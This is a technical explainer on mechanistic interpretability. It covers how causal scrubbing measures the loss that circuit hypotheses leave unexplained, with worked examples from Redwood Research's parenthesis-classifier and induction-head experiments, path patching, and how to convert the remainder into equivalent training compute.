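# What the Loss Left Unexplained by Circuit Hypotheses Shows About Neural Network Computation

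## What the unexplained remainder is and how it is calculated

A circuit hypothesis is a claim about which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour, and often about what each part computes. Researchers test such a claim by running the network while replacing every activation that should not matter under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis were complete and correct, the network would perform as well as before. It usually performs worse, and the unexplained remainder is the lost performance, which the hypothesis does not account for.

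*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The circuits approach within that field grew out of work on vision models around 2020, which treated networks as compositions of interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. On that view, a good hypothesis should leave little of the loss unexplained. A large remainder might mean that the researchers overlooked something, that the network's computation does not divide so neatly into features and algorithms, or that the test itself added to the loss.

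### Loss, components and circuits

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed, measured in nats. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Researchers average the loss over many predictions. Because the scale is logarithmic, a rise of 0.1 nats in the average means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens has fallen by about a tenth, and a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good predictions.

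Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, from which later components take their input. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one component's contribution and leave the others unchanged.

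This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits in the small language model GPT-2. In its graph, the nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one component's output into another's input. The graph is dense, because each component receives an edge from every component in earlier layers. More generally, a component is any part that a researcher can replace on its own, down to a single neuron. A circuit is a small subset of these components and edges that is hypothesised to produce the behaviour. The weakest hypotheses only list the circuit's members. Stronger ones also specify what each member does.

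Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the numbers it outputs on a given input, to remove the information it carries about that input. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on a different input (resampling ablation).

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, published *Causal Scrubbing*, a general method for testing circuit hypotheses. Until then, each interpretability paper had devised its own checks, and judging the results required close knowledge of both the model and the explanation. Causal scrubbing derives the whole experiment mechanically from the hypothesis and produces a single number.

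A researcher first has to write the hypothesis down as three objects:

- a graph of the network's actual computation, up to and including the calculation of the loss, which must give the same output as the network on every input in the dataset;
- a simpler graph, the interpretation, whose nodes compute features that a person can read;
- a mapping that assigns each node of the interpretation to a different node of the network, and each edge to an edge.

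Under the hypothesis, any part of the network that the mapping leaves out is unimportant. Before mapping, the researcher may redraw the network's graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms or grouping several components together, as long as the output stays the same. The mapping pairs up nodes but does not specify how to turn a feature's value into activations. The method therefore tests a somewhat weaker claim, that if two inputs have the same value for the feature, the corresponding component's activations on those inputs should be interchangeable.

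In the post's toy example, a small network receives three numbers and has to predict a true-or-false label. Under the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, component B computes whether the second does, and component D uses their outputs to compute whether at least one of the two numbers exceeds 3. The hypothesis gives no role to the third number or to component C. One run of the test, with numbers chosen here for illustration, goes as follows.

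1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7). The final output will count as right or wrong by this input's label.
2. Work backwards from the output. D should carry only the answer to "does at least one exceed 3?", which is yes. Draw another input with the same answer, say (8, 0, 4), and compute D as if for that one.
3. D reads from A, B and C. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, draw one that agrees on the second number, such as (2, 3, 8). For C, draw any input at all.
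4. A receives all three numbers, though only the first should matter to it. Keep the 9 and take the other two from a further random input. Treat B in the same way.
5. Run the components forward on this patchwork and record the loss. Repeat for many reference inputs and take the average, which is the scrubbed loss.

All the unimportant inputs to a given node come from the same randomly chosen example. If each came from a different example, the score would depend on whether the researcher had represented an attention layer as one node or as a dozen.

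The procedure makes every swap that the hypothesis permits, all at once, so a more specific hypothesis is tested more strictly. If someone claims only that the whole network matters, none of the permitted swaps affect the loss, and the remainder is zero even though nothing has been explained. A small remainder is therefore more informative the more specific the hypothesis is. It doesn't prove the hypothesis, because some false hypotheses also leave a small remainder.

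### Loss recovered and the remainder

Two formulas turn the scrubbed loss into a result:

unexplained remainder = scrubbed loss − original loss

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The original loss is the intact network's loss on the same data. The baseline loss represents knowing nothing about how the network works. Loss recovered is 100% if the scrubbed network does as well as the intact one and 0% if it does no better than the baseline. Subtracting loss recovered from 100% gives the unexplained remainder as a share of the gap between the baseline and original losses.

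Under the second formula, loss recovered is negative when the scrubbed network does worse than the baseline, and exceeds 100% when the swaps make the network better than it was. This can happen because some components are harmful on the data in question. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that applies a useful heuristic and has other components that suppress it where it would misfire. On a dataset where the heuristic always works, the suppressing components only raise the loss, so scrambling them lowers it. The remainder is therefore a net figure, and it may be near zero because an accidental gain in one place offsets a real loss in another.

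Researchers choose the baseline. The causal scrubbing paper uses shuffled labels, scoring each of the intact network's outputs against the label of some other input. The paper's reason is that this reproduces the loss under the emptiest possible hypothesis, that the network's output is unrelated to its input.

### How much the baseline matters: the parenthesis classifier

One of the method's first applications shows how much this choice can change the percentage. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and it does this almost perfectly on random strings.

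Their hypothesis has three parts. (In the names of the heads, the first digit is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.)

- Three heads matter directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones, and head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get what they need from the first parenthesis and from head 0.0, which computes the proportion of open parentheses.
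- Head 2.1 works from a separate depth check at each position in the string.

The final version of the hypothesis allows so many swaps that a single run can combine 51 different inputs, 42 of which feed into head 2.1.

| What the test scores | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact classifier | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Part one of the hypothesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
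| Parts one and two | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Parts one and three | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three parts | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels (the baseline) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |

The full hypothesis recovers (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 72%, and leaves a remainder of 1.22 nats. In the dataset, 26% of the strings are balanced, and a rule that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of only 0.573. On the same scale, that rule scores 87%, more than the hypothesis does, as the last row of the table shows. If the rule is used as the baseline instead, the hypothesis recovers about −113%, but the remainder is still 1.22 nats.

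The two baselines are far apart because shuffling the labels penalises confident predictions. The intact classifier puts nearly all its probability on one answer for every input. When its outputs are paired with shuffled labels, about 39% of the pairs disagree, and each disagreement adds around 11 nats of loss on average. A constant guess spreads its probability across the answers, so it never incurs a loss that large.

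The authors conceded in a comment that the comparison belonged in their table, but they defended the result. Resampled activations keep their usual spread, so the scrubbed classifier remains very confident even where the swaps have made it wrong. They expected that fitting a simple linear rescaling to its outputs to reduce that confidence would make it do much better than the constant guess, but they reported no such experiment. The accuracy column gives this prediction some support, since the scrubbed classifier is right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. Another commenter replied that people should not be expected to care about numbers worse than a constant without very extensive justification.

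Both sides have a point, because the 1.22 nats are the sum of information that the swaps destroyed and output confidence that is no longer justified, and the loss alone does not separate the two. A few months after publication, one of the authors commented on such percentages under Redwood Research's post: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A report of loss recovered should at least include the baseline, and preferably the raw losses too.

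### Faithfulness and completeness

Many papers on circuits report faithfulness instead, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. Loss recovered compares the network's output with the correct answers in the data, whereas faithfulness compares the circuit's output with the full network's, even where the network is wrong. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) measures faithfulness by logit difference, the gap between the raw scores for the correct answer and a wrong one, scaled so that the full network gets 1 and a completely ablated network gets 0. *MechRL* uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and divides it by the divergence that results from cutting every edge. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), some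 researchers prefer KL divergence because it covers the whole vocabulary, while others prefer task accuracy because most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to the task. These scores need not agree with loss recovered. For example, if a model outputs the sine of its input on data where the right answer is always zero, a scrubbed version that outputs the cosine has the same average squared error over a full cycle. Its loss recovered is therefore 100%, although nearly every individual answer has changed. A reader of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* proposed comparing output distributions for this sort of reason. The reply was that sometimes the thing to explain is just one average quantity, and a test should not require an explanation of anything more.

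High faithfulness does not guarantee a small remainder under causal scrubbing, which also swaps activations inside the circuit wherever the hypothesis assigns them a meaning. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that very fine-grained circuits had good faithfulness under mean ablation, in models whose sparse weights make circuits easier to find. These circuits were not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, and in early trials even one of its conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

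A circuit is complete if it includes every component that the network uses for the behaviour, including redundant ones. An incomplete circuit can still be faithful, because leaving out a component that only duplicates another's work doesn't change the behaviour while the other is present. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit was complete, the network should then do no better than one with every component ablated, so a perfect circuit scores 0 for completeness, as well as 1 for faithfulness. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses a stricter criterion, which is that the circuit and the full network should still behave alike after any given subset of components is removed from both.

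### Where the remainder could come from

There are eight candidate sources, and several may contribute to the same remainder.

- The network may spread part of the behaviour over many components, each with a contribution too small for anyone to have put it in the circuit.
- Backup pathways may take over when an ablation disables the main one, so that the measured loss no longer reflects how the intact network divides the work.
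- Features may share neurons, in which case replacing an activation to scramble one feature disturbs others as well.
- Circuits whose units are learned features inherit an error, because those features reconstruct the network's activations only approximately.
- The network may rely on a collection of narrow heuristics, each good for a few inputs, where the hypothesis describes a single algorithm.
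- The hypothesis may simply be wrong about which components matter or what they compute.
- The replacement method may create loss of its own, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) finds that even the way researchers implement the ablation of a single head matters to the result.
- Sampling adds variation, since every score rests on a limited set of prompts, a random choice of swaps and, in most studies, one trained copy of the network.

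## Where the missing loss went in the induction-head experiments

In 2022 Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. The standard account of these heads recovered 35% of the reduction in loss they provide. The researchers then identified most of what the account left out, one pathway at a time, until recovery reached about 90%. This is one of the few cases where we can see what a large unexplained remainder consisted of.

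### Induction heads and the textbook account

An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and every earlier one. It attends more to positions whose keys match the query better, then adds an attention-weighted mix of the positions' value vectors to the residual stream at the current position. A hypothesis about a head therefore has to specify where the head's queries, keys and values come from.

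Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again. An induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the predicted probability that B comes next. In Redwood's example, the tokenizer splits the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared in full, "ley" is a good guess after the next "urs".

The difficulty is finding B, because B's own embedding (the vector that stands for the token) holds no trace of the token before it. This is why the mechanism needs two layers, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described the minimal version in 2021, and noted that more complex ones were possible:

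1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about A onto the position of B.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the embedding of the second A, and its key at B's position from the previous-token head's output. The two match, so the head attends to B.
3. The value comes from B's embedding, and the head's output raises the probability of B.

Barez and colleagues still describe these two kinds of heads as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model. Redwood's experiments tested the stronger claim that the three inputs on the list account for everything the heads contribute to the loss.

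In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood described a rough test on two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple rule based on the first token of the text and exact matches of the current token recovered only about 65%. Extending the rule to matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

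### The model and the 0.053 nats

The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers used its attention patterns to pick out heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head.

The induction-head experiments measured loss only on predictions where the current token was on a list of tokens for which induction tends to help. The list came from comparing two simple predictors. One used only how often each possible next token follows the current token overall. The other adjusted those frequencies according to what had followed the current token earlier in the same text. A token went on the list if the second predictor's average loss was lower by at least a small margin. The selection ignored whether induction would help in the particular case, so the data also include predictions where it fails.

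The intact model had a loss of 0.160 nats on these predictions. When the researchers took the outputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6 from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 nats is what the two heads contribute, and every percentage in Redwood's results is a share of it. The rest of the model ran on the real text, so the percentages concern only what goes into the two heads. The researchers paired each example with the same unrelated text in every experiment, which made the comparisons less noisy.

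### From 35% to 91%

The researchers first tested the three claims of the textbook account separately. Recovery was 90% when values came from embeddings alone, 51% when queries came from embeddings alone, and 79% when keys came from the previous-token head alone. The key test was strict because it also required head 0.0 to pass on nothing but the previous token. With all three restrictions applied together, recovery was 35%, which left 0.034 nats unexplained. Redwood had asked some of the people who wrote the induction-heads paper to guess this figure, and their guesses were roughly right, so specialists evidently already regarded the account as a simplification.

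| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Average attention of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Three-token window | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Four first-layer heads left unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Identity attention | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
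| Typical and atypical attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The first refinement brought back the other heads in the first layer. Many of them attend substantially to the current token, so they add a predictable transformation of it to the residual stream. The induction heads could have learned to rely on this transformed copy as well as on the embedding. Other heads might also attend to the previous token and help form the keys. The researchers let this information through but took the attention patterns from the unrelated text. The induction heads could then use how the first-layer heads generally attend, but not how they respond to the particular text. Recovery rose to 62% overall and was 97% for the values.

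An induction head might respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as in a repeat of "D", "urs", than when only one does, so the researchers next let the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. Recovery reached 76%, and this three-token window was the smallest that captured nearly all of the gain from widening.

The next gap came from the averaging. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All copies have the same embedding, so the output is the same as if the head attended only to the current token. But the copies appear at different positions in different texts, so swapping in an attention pattern from an unrelated text makes the head attend to the wrong positions and destroys information that the real pattern would have preserved. The previous-token head also sometimes departs from its usual pattern.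 When the researchers left these four heads unscrubbed in the calculation of queries and keys, recovery rose to 91%.

That version specifies little about what the four heads do. The researchers therefore split the output of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into two parts: what each head would output if it attended only to the current token (identity attention), and a correction. They took the correction from the unrelated text and recovered 86% of the loss.

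An appendix adds one more refinement, for the previous-token head. This head often attends elsewhere after "a", "an" or certain quotation marks, or when the current token is "to" or a full stop. The researchers used these rules to sort positions into typical and atypical, and swapped attention patterns only between positions of the same type. This brought recovery to 89%, the figure in Redwood's introduction, although the main series of experiments ends at 86%.

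### How errors in queries, keys and values compound

The last column of the table, which is not Redwood's, is the product of the separate figures for queries, keys and values. In every row, it is within 1.5 points of the joint result.

One would expect this if each fault independently removed a fixed fraction of the heads' benefit. A head that attends to the wrong position copies the wrong token, however accurate its values are. Likewise, if a bad query has already removed the benefit on a prediction, a bad key does no further harm there. If the shortfalls added up instead, the textbook account would lose 49, 21 and 10 points and recover 20%, well below the 35% that Redwood measured.

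The six close matches are weaker evidence for the pattern than they seem. When the shortfalls are small, multiplying and adding give almost the same answer, and from the three-token window onwards the two predictions differ by two points at most. They differ clearly only for the textbook account. The rows are also not independent, because they come from the same two heads and share several figures.

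The results for Redwood's parenthesis classifier don't follow the rule. If the second and third parts of the hypothesis about the classifier each lost a fixed fraction of what the first part recovered, all three together should recover about 79%, but they recovered 72%. Errors can evidently compound faster than they would if those fractions simply multiplied.

Even so, the induction result is a reason for caution in interpreting large joint remainders. If the recovered fractions did multiply, a hypothesis with ten parts that each recovered 95% of the loss alone would recover only about 60% when all ten were tested together. The missing 40% would then come from ten small omissions rather than any large mistake.

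### Specificity against recovery

Recovery rose partly because the hypotheses became weaker. Each refinement until the fourth let more of the real text reach the induction heads, which made the test less strict. The rise from 35% to 91% therefore does not by itself prove that the added pathways are the right ones.

Most of the behaviour the researchers added to the hypothesis was visible in the attention patterns, and they kept the additions narrow. When the hypothesis recovered 76% of the loss, the test was still scrambling everything the queries and keys could receive from more than two tokens back, along with all the ways the first-layer heads adjust their attention to the text.

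Most of the drop from 91% back to 86% came from the irregular behaviour of the previous-token head, 0.0, and very little from the more specific claim about the three copy-matching heads. Under identity attention, recovery for the queries fell by only one point, from 98% to 97%. Recovery for the keys fell from 97% to 91% because the researchers went back to the three-token version for them, which scrambles the previous-token head's attention.

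Vagueness about which connections belong to a circuit can also inflate its score, and this is harder to notice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task similar to induction in five Pythia models. They scored each circuit both by keeping only the edges that the search algorithm had selected and by keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The looser method raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A score for "the induction circuit" therefore means little unless the report states which connections the test left intact.

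In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Arthur Conmy and colleagues searched for induction circuits in a two-layer Redwood model with 305 edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, removes edges whose effect on the output falls below a threshold, so a lower threshold keeps more edges. As a control, they ran it on a network with shuffled weights that could no longer perform induction. The circuits from the trained network matched the original model's output much more closely than those from the shuffled network, which suggests that having many edges to choose from is not enough to produce a good fit.

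### Path patching on the same heads

Redwood returned to the question the next year with a simpler method, described in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023). The method divides a network into paths from input to output. It feeds the real text to the paths that are important according to the hypothesis, and a single unrelated text to all the others. This tests where information flows, but not what each component computes. The model is probably the same one used in the scrubbing work, since it has the same design, training data and head numbers.

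Causal scrubbing gives a net change in loss, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the absolute change on each token, so any departure from the original model counts against the hypothesis. One of their examples is an article that mentions the "Newport Folk" festival and later "Newport Jazz". At the second "Newport", the original model uses induction and wrongly predicts "Folk". The patched model is worse at induction, so its loss on "Jazz" is lower. Under causal scrubbing, this lower loss would count in the hypothesis's favour.

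By this standard, the textbook paths explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on ordinary text, with no selection of tokens. Adding paths through all the first-layer heads at the relevant positions raised the figure to 48.6%, and a three-token window raised it to 55.2%. The additions were much the same as in the scrubbing work, and three tokens was again the shortest window that performed well.

The researchers then looked at the tokens where the patched model still did worse. Many were names that had appeared earlier in the text, in places where induction gave no reason to expect them. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also performs what they call parroting, in which it attends to tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them, and makes the model more likely to predict them. Including the paths that parroting requires brought the total to 73.5%.

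The added first-layer paths help carry out induction, whereas parroting is a second behaviour of the same head, so even a perfect account of induction could leave some of the loss unexplained. The paper's results on subsets of the data support this reading. Before the researchers added the parroting paths, the hypothesis left an error of 0.219 nats out of 0.907 on tokens where induction helps, explaining 76%. On less common tokens that had already appeared in the text, it left 0.777 out of 1.444, explaining 46%. These percentages are approximate, because the same results imply 44% for the full data, while the paper elsewhere gives 55.2%.

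The multiplication rule fails here as well, but this time its prediction is too low. Under the textbook account, values, queries and keys separately explained 64%, 49% and 53%. Their product is 17%, while the joint figure is 28%. After the first refinement, the product is 35% and the joint figure is 49%. Absolute errors probably combine differently because a rise in loss from one fault can cancel a fall from another on the same token. The close fit in the scrubbing results seems to depend on how loss is measured.

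### Induction circuits in later work

Models trained on synthetic tasks can learn the textbook mechanism almost exactly. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) follows a transformer that learns to find an earlier match and copy what came after it. When the loss drops, the roles separate cleanly by layer, with first-layer heads becoming previous-token heads and second-layer heads becoming induction heads. The model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* has only one head per layer, so its induction head has no other first-layer heads to draw on. Redwood's model was trained on ordinary web text and had seven first-layer heads besides the previous-token head, which may be why its induction heads used so many sources.

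In Redwood's model, the textbook account was weakest on the queries, and later studies also find queries that depend on earlier heads. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examines Qwen3-4B, a far larger language model, after rounding its activations to low precision. Restoring the full-precision signals one path at a time reveals an early head that feeds both the queries and the keys of heads in layers 22 to 24. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) finds that first-layer heads help build the queries as well as the keys in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text. A query from the embedding alone would be useless in these models, because the position to be predicted holds only a mask token.

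The induction circuit from the ACDC work also did better than most of the six published circuits that Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested statistically in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. After they removed the induction circuit, they could not detect any statistical dependence between how well the rest of the network did on an example and how well the intact model did. They also found no unnecessary edges in the circuit. But it failed the equivalence test, under which the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a given example. These results would fit a remainder that adds to the main mechanism but contains no second mechanism able to do the job alone. The evidence is limited, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test would miss a real dependence.

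### The last 9–14%

The textbook account left 65 points of the heads' contribution unexplained. Redwood's main series ended with two hypotheses. The more specific one, the identity-attention version, recovered 51 of those points, and the looser one recovered 56. Most of the unexplained contribution therefore came from real pathways through the first layer that the textbook account had left out. Only a small part can have come from noise or from contributions too diffuse to describe.

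The rest of the missing loss is harder to assign. Adding a few crude rules about quotation marks and common words recovered three of the last 14 points, and the researchers knew of other irregularities in the previous-token head they had not tried to describe. At 91%, the separate shortfalls for queries, keys and values were two or three points each, so no single omission stands out. Head 1.5's parroting could account for some of the gap even on the selected tokens.

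The swaps could also account for some of the missing loss. If the previous-token head attends elsewhere in the unrelated text, swapping in that pattern breaks a match the intact model would have made. The amounts are also very small, between 0.005 and 0.007 nats, and Redwood gave no margins of error for its percentages. We can't tell from these experiments whether a better description would remove the last few percentage points or whether some would remain under any hypothesis of this kind.

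## The remainder expressed as a smaller or less trained model

A hypothesis about a whole language model can recover a very high percentage of the loss and still fall far short of the model's performance, because most of the loss is easy to remove. A simple table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence closes most of the gap in loss between random guessing and a state-of-the-art model, but it still predicts worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

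Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that doubling a model's parameters multiplies its loss by about 0.95. For example, if a model has a loss of 3.0 nats, a model half its size would have a loss of about 3.16 nats. On a scale where a uniform guess over about 50,000 tokens (10.8 nats) scores 0% and the larger model scores 100%, the smaller model would score 98%.

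Instead of the percentage, researchers can report which smaller or less trained model has the same loss as the scrubbed network. They usually express this as a fraction of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

### From scrubbed loss to training compute

The conversion relies on a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many models that predicts loss from size, data or compute. It takes four steps:

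1. Measure the original loss and the scrubbed loss on the same text.
2. Obtain a curve of loss against training compute, from models with the same tokenizer and similar training, tested on that text. The curve should show the best loss at each budget. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), for instance, keeps only the lowest-loss run at each level of compute before fitting.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches each of the two losses.
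4. Divide the compute for the scrubbed loss by the compute for the original loss.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.050 when the compute is well allocated between model size and training time. The constants cancel in the division, which leaves

equivalent compute = (original loss / scrubbed loss)^(1/0.05) = (original loss / scrubbed loss)^20

In the example, a hypothesis that recovers 95% leaves 5% of 7.8 nats, or 0.39 nats, unexplained. Scrubbing raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.39. Since (3.0/3.39)^20 is about 0.09, the scrubbed network predicts about as well as a model trained with 9% of the compute.

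| Loss recovered | Scrubbed loss (nats) | Equivalent compute | Equivalent parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.08 | 60% | 71% |
| 98% | 3.16 | 36% | 51% |
| 95% | 3.39 | 9% | 20% |
| 90% | 3.78 | 1% | 5% |

The last column uses Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size, 0.076, which applies to models trained to convergence on ample data. The parameter count falls more slowly than compute because a smaller model also needs less training.

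The baseline affects only the first column. The conversion uses the two raw losses, not the baseline, so this measure avoids the dispute over shuffled labels and constant guesses that complicated the parenthesis classifier's score.

### What an irreducible loss changes

A pure power law implies that enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Text is not that predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must eventually flatten. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor:

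predicted loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of natural text. The second term is the cost of a finite model and the third the cost of finite training. The same remainder can therefore be expressed as a smaller model trained on the same text (hold D fixed and solve for N) or as a model of the same size trained on less text (hold N fixed and solve for D). If compute is always split in the best way, the formula reduces to a floor plus a power of compute, and the conversion becomes

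equivalent compute = ((original loss − E) / (scrubbed loss − E))^(1/exponent)

The floor and the exponent have to come from the same fit. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits one set of training runs with and without a floor. The exponent is 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with a floor of about 0.99. In the example, the fit without a floor converts 98%, 95% and 90% recovery into 32%, 6% and 0.5% of the compute, and the fit with a floor converts them into 32%, 7% and 0.6%. The results barely differ because the larger exponent offsets the floor. Adding the same floor while keeping an exponent of 0.05 would wrongly lower the figure for 98% recovery from 36% to 22%.

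The floor matters more for strong models, whose losses are closer to it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving it out can understate exponents by a factor of more than two. If, again for illustration, the floor is 1.7 nats and the exponent is 0.15, recovering 98% of the loss corresponds to 47% of the compute for the model with a loss of 3.0, but only 5% for a stronger model with a loss of 2.0. The pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 gives 19% for the stronger model. The same percentage of loss recovered can therefore represent a much larger shortfall in compute for a better model.

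Long extrapolations are also risky. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* reports that no single exponent fits its data well, because the loss falls faster at small scale (an exponent of about 0.115) than at large scale (about 0.032). An answer such as "1% of the compute" relies on the curve at a scale a hundred times smaller than the original model. Models that small take comparatively little compute to train, so it is safer to train a few and measure their losses.

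### GPT-4 with an autoencoder spliced in

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied this measure to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which here had 16 million entries. The researchers then replaced the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers on it.

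The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* likewise equates the result to training with about a tenth of the compute. On the more common scale, where 0% is the loss after setting the residual stream to zero, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%.

Gao and colleagues proposed the compute measure because of this contrast. Zeroing the residual stream at one layer erases everything the network has computed from the text so far, which raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Under the pure power law in the worked example, 98.2% would correspond to about 40% of the compute, four times the reported figure. Part of the difference may come from the harsher baseline, and part from GPT-4 having its own scaling curve.

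The 10% is not the share of GPT-4 that anyone understands. The autoencoder replaced activations at one layer only, and the rest of the network ran as usual. The test also did not require anyone to know what the features meant, and OpenAI acknowledges that many of them are hard to interpret. An explanation that replaced the features with written descriptions would probably lose more. (What the autoencoder's own error contains is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

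The method is also harder to apply outside a large laboratory. Gao and colleagues had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but researchers who study a single released model may have to train such a series themselves. The extra work may be unnecessary for comparing two autoencoders at the same layer of the same model, because the ordinary percentage ranks them in the same order.

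### How much has to be explained?

The compute measure was central to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from December 2023 in which Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued about how complete an explanation needs to be. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of Redwood Research, were sceptical of the field's progress, while Nanda, of Google DeepMind, was more hopeful.

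Greenblatt wanted to place the loss an explanation achieves on a curve of loss against training compute. He argued that the abilities worth explaining in GPT-4 are largely the ones GPT-2 lacks, yet the smallest GPT-2 already closes most of the gap in loss between GPT-4 and a network with its activations replaced by averages. Using as his baseline a predictor that uses only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs, he estimated that recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text would leave something no better than GPT-3.5. He put the necessary level at about 99%, and said that he should double-check the numbers. An explanation that recovered 90% might cover only abilities that were never a safety concern.

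A rough calculation suggests his estimate is plausible for a strong model. If the strong model has a loss of 2.0 and the baseline is 6.0, then with the floor and exponent used above, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 2.12 and score 97%. For the weaker model with a loss of 3.0, under the pure power law, a tenth of the compute gives a score of about 88%. The 99% bar therefore depends on how good the model is and doesn't apply to small models.

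Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but questioned the 99% bar. He expected models to be a big stack of dull heuristics that interact in complicated ways, which would make 99% extraordinarily difficult to reach. He also argued that GPT-4's advantage comes mostly from a few crucial places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from being slightly better everywhere. He cited as evidence work on much smaller models, in which larger models differed mainly by having more tokens with a loss near zero. If that holds for GPT-4, an explanation might capture some of its distinctive abilities and still have a poor average loss. Greenblatt accepted that this could happen, but pointed out that one could not tell from the loss alone.

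They also disagreed about what a shortfall means. Nanda thought some of it might come from clumsy ablations that put the network in an unfamiliar state, and suggested retraining the rest of the model around the explanation to compensate. The reply was that the explanation might be wrong in an important way.

One suggestion was to measure how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation recovers. The objection that this only rescales the percentage, without settling how high it needs to be, is correct, but the rescaled number is easier to read. In the worked example, a score of 95% becomes 50% if the baseline is a model trained with 1% of the compute.

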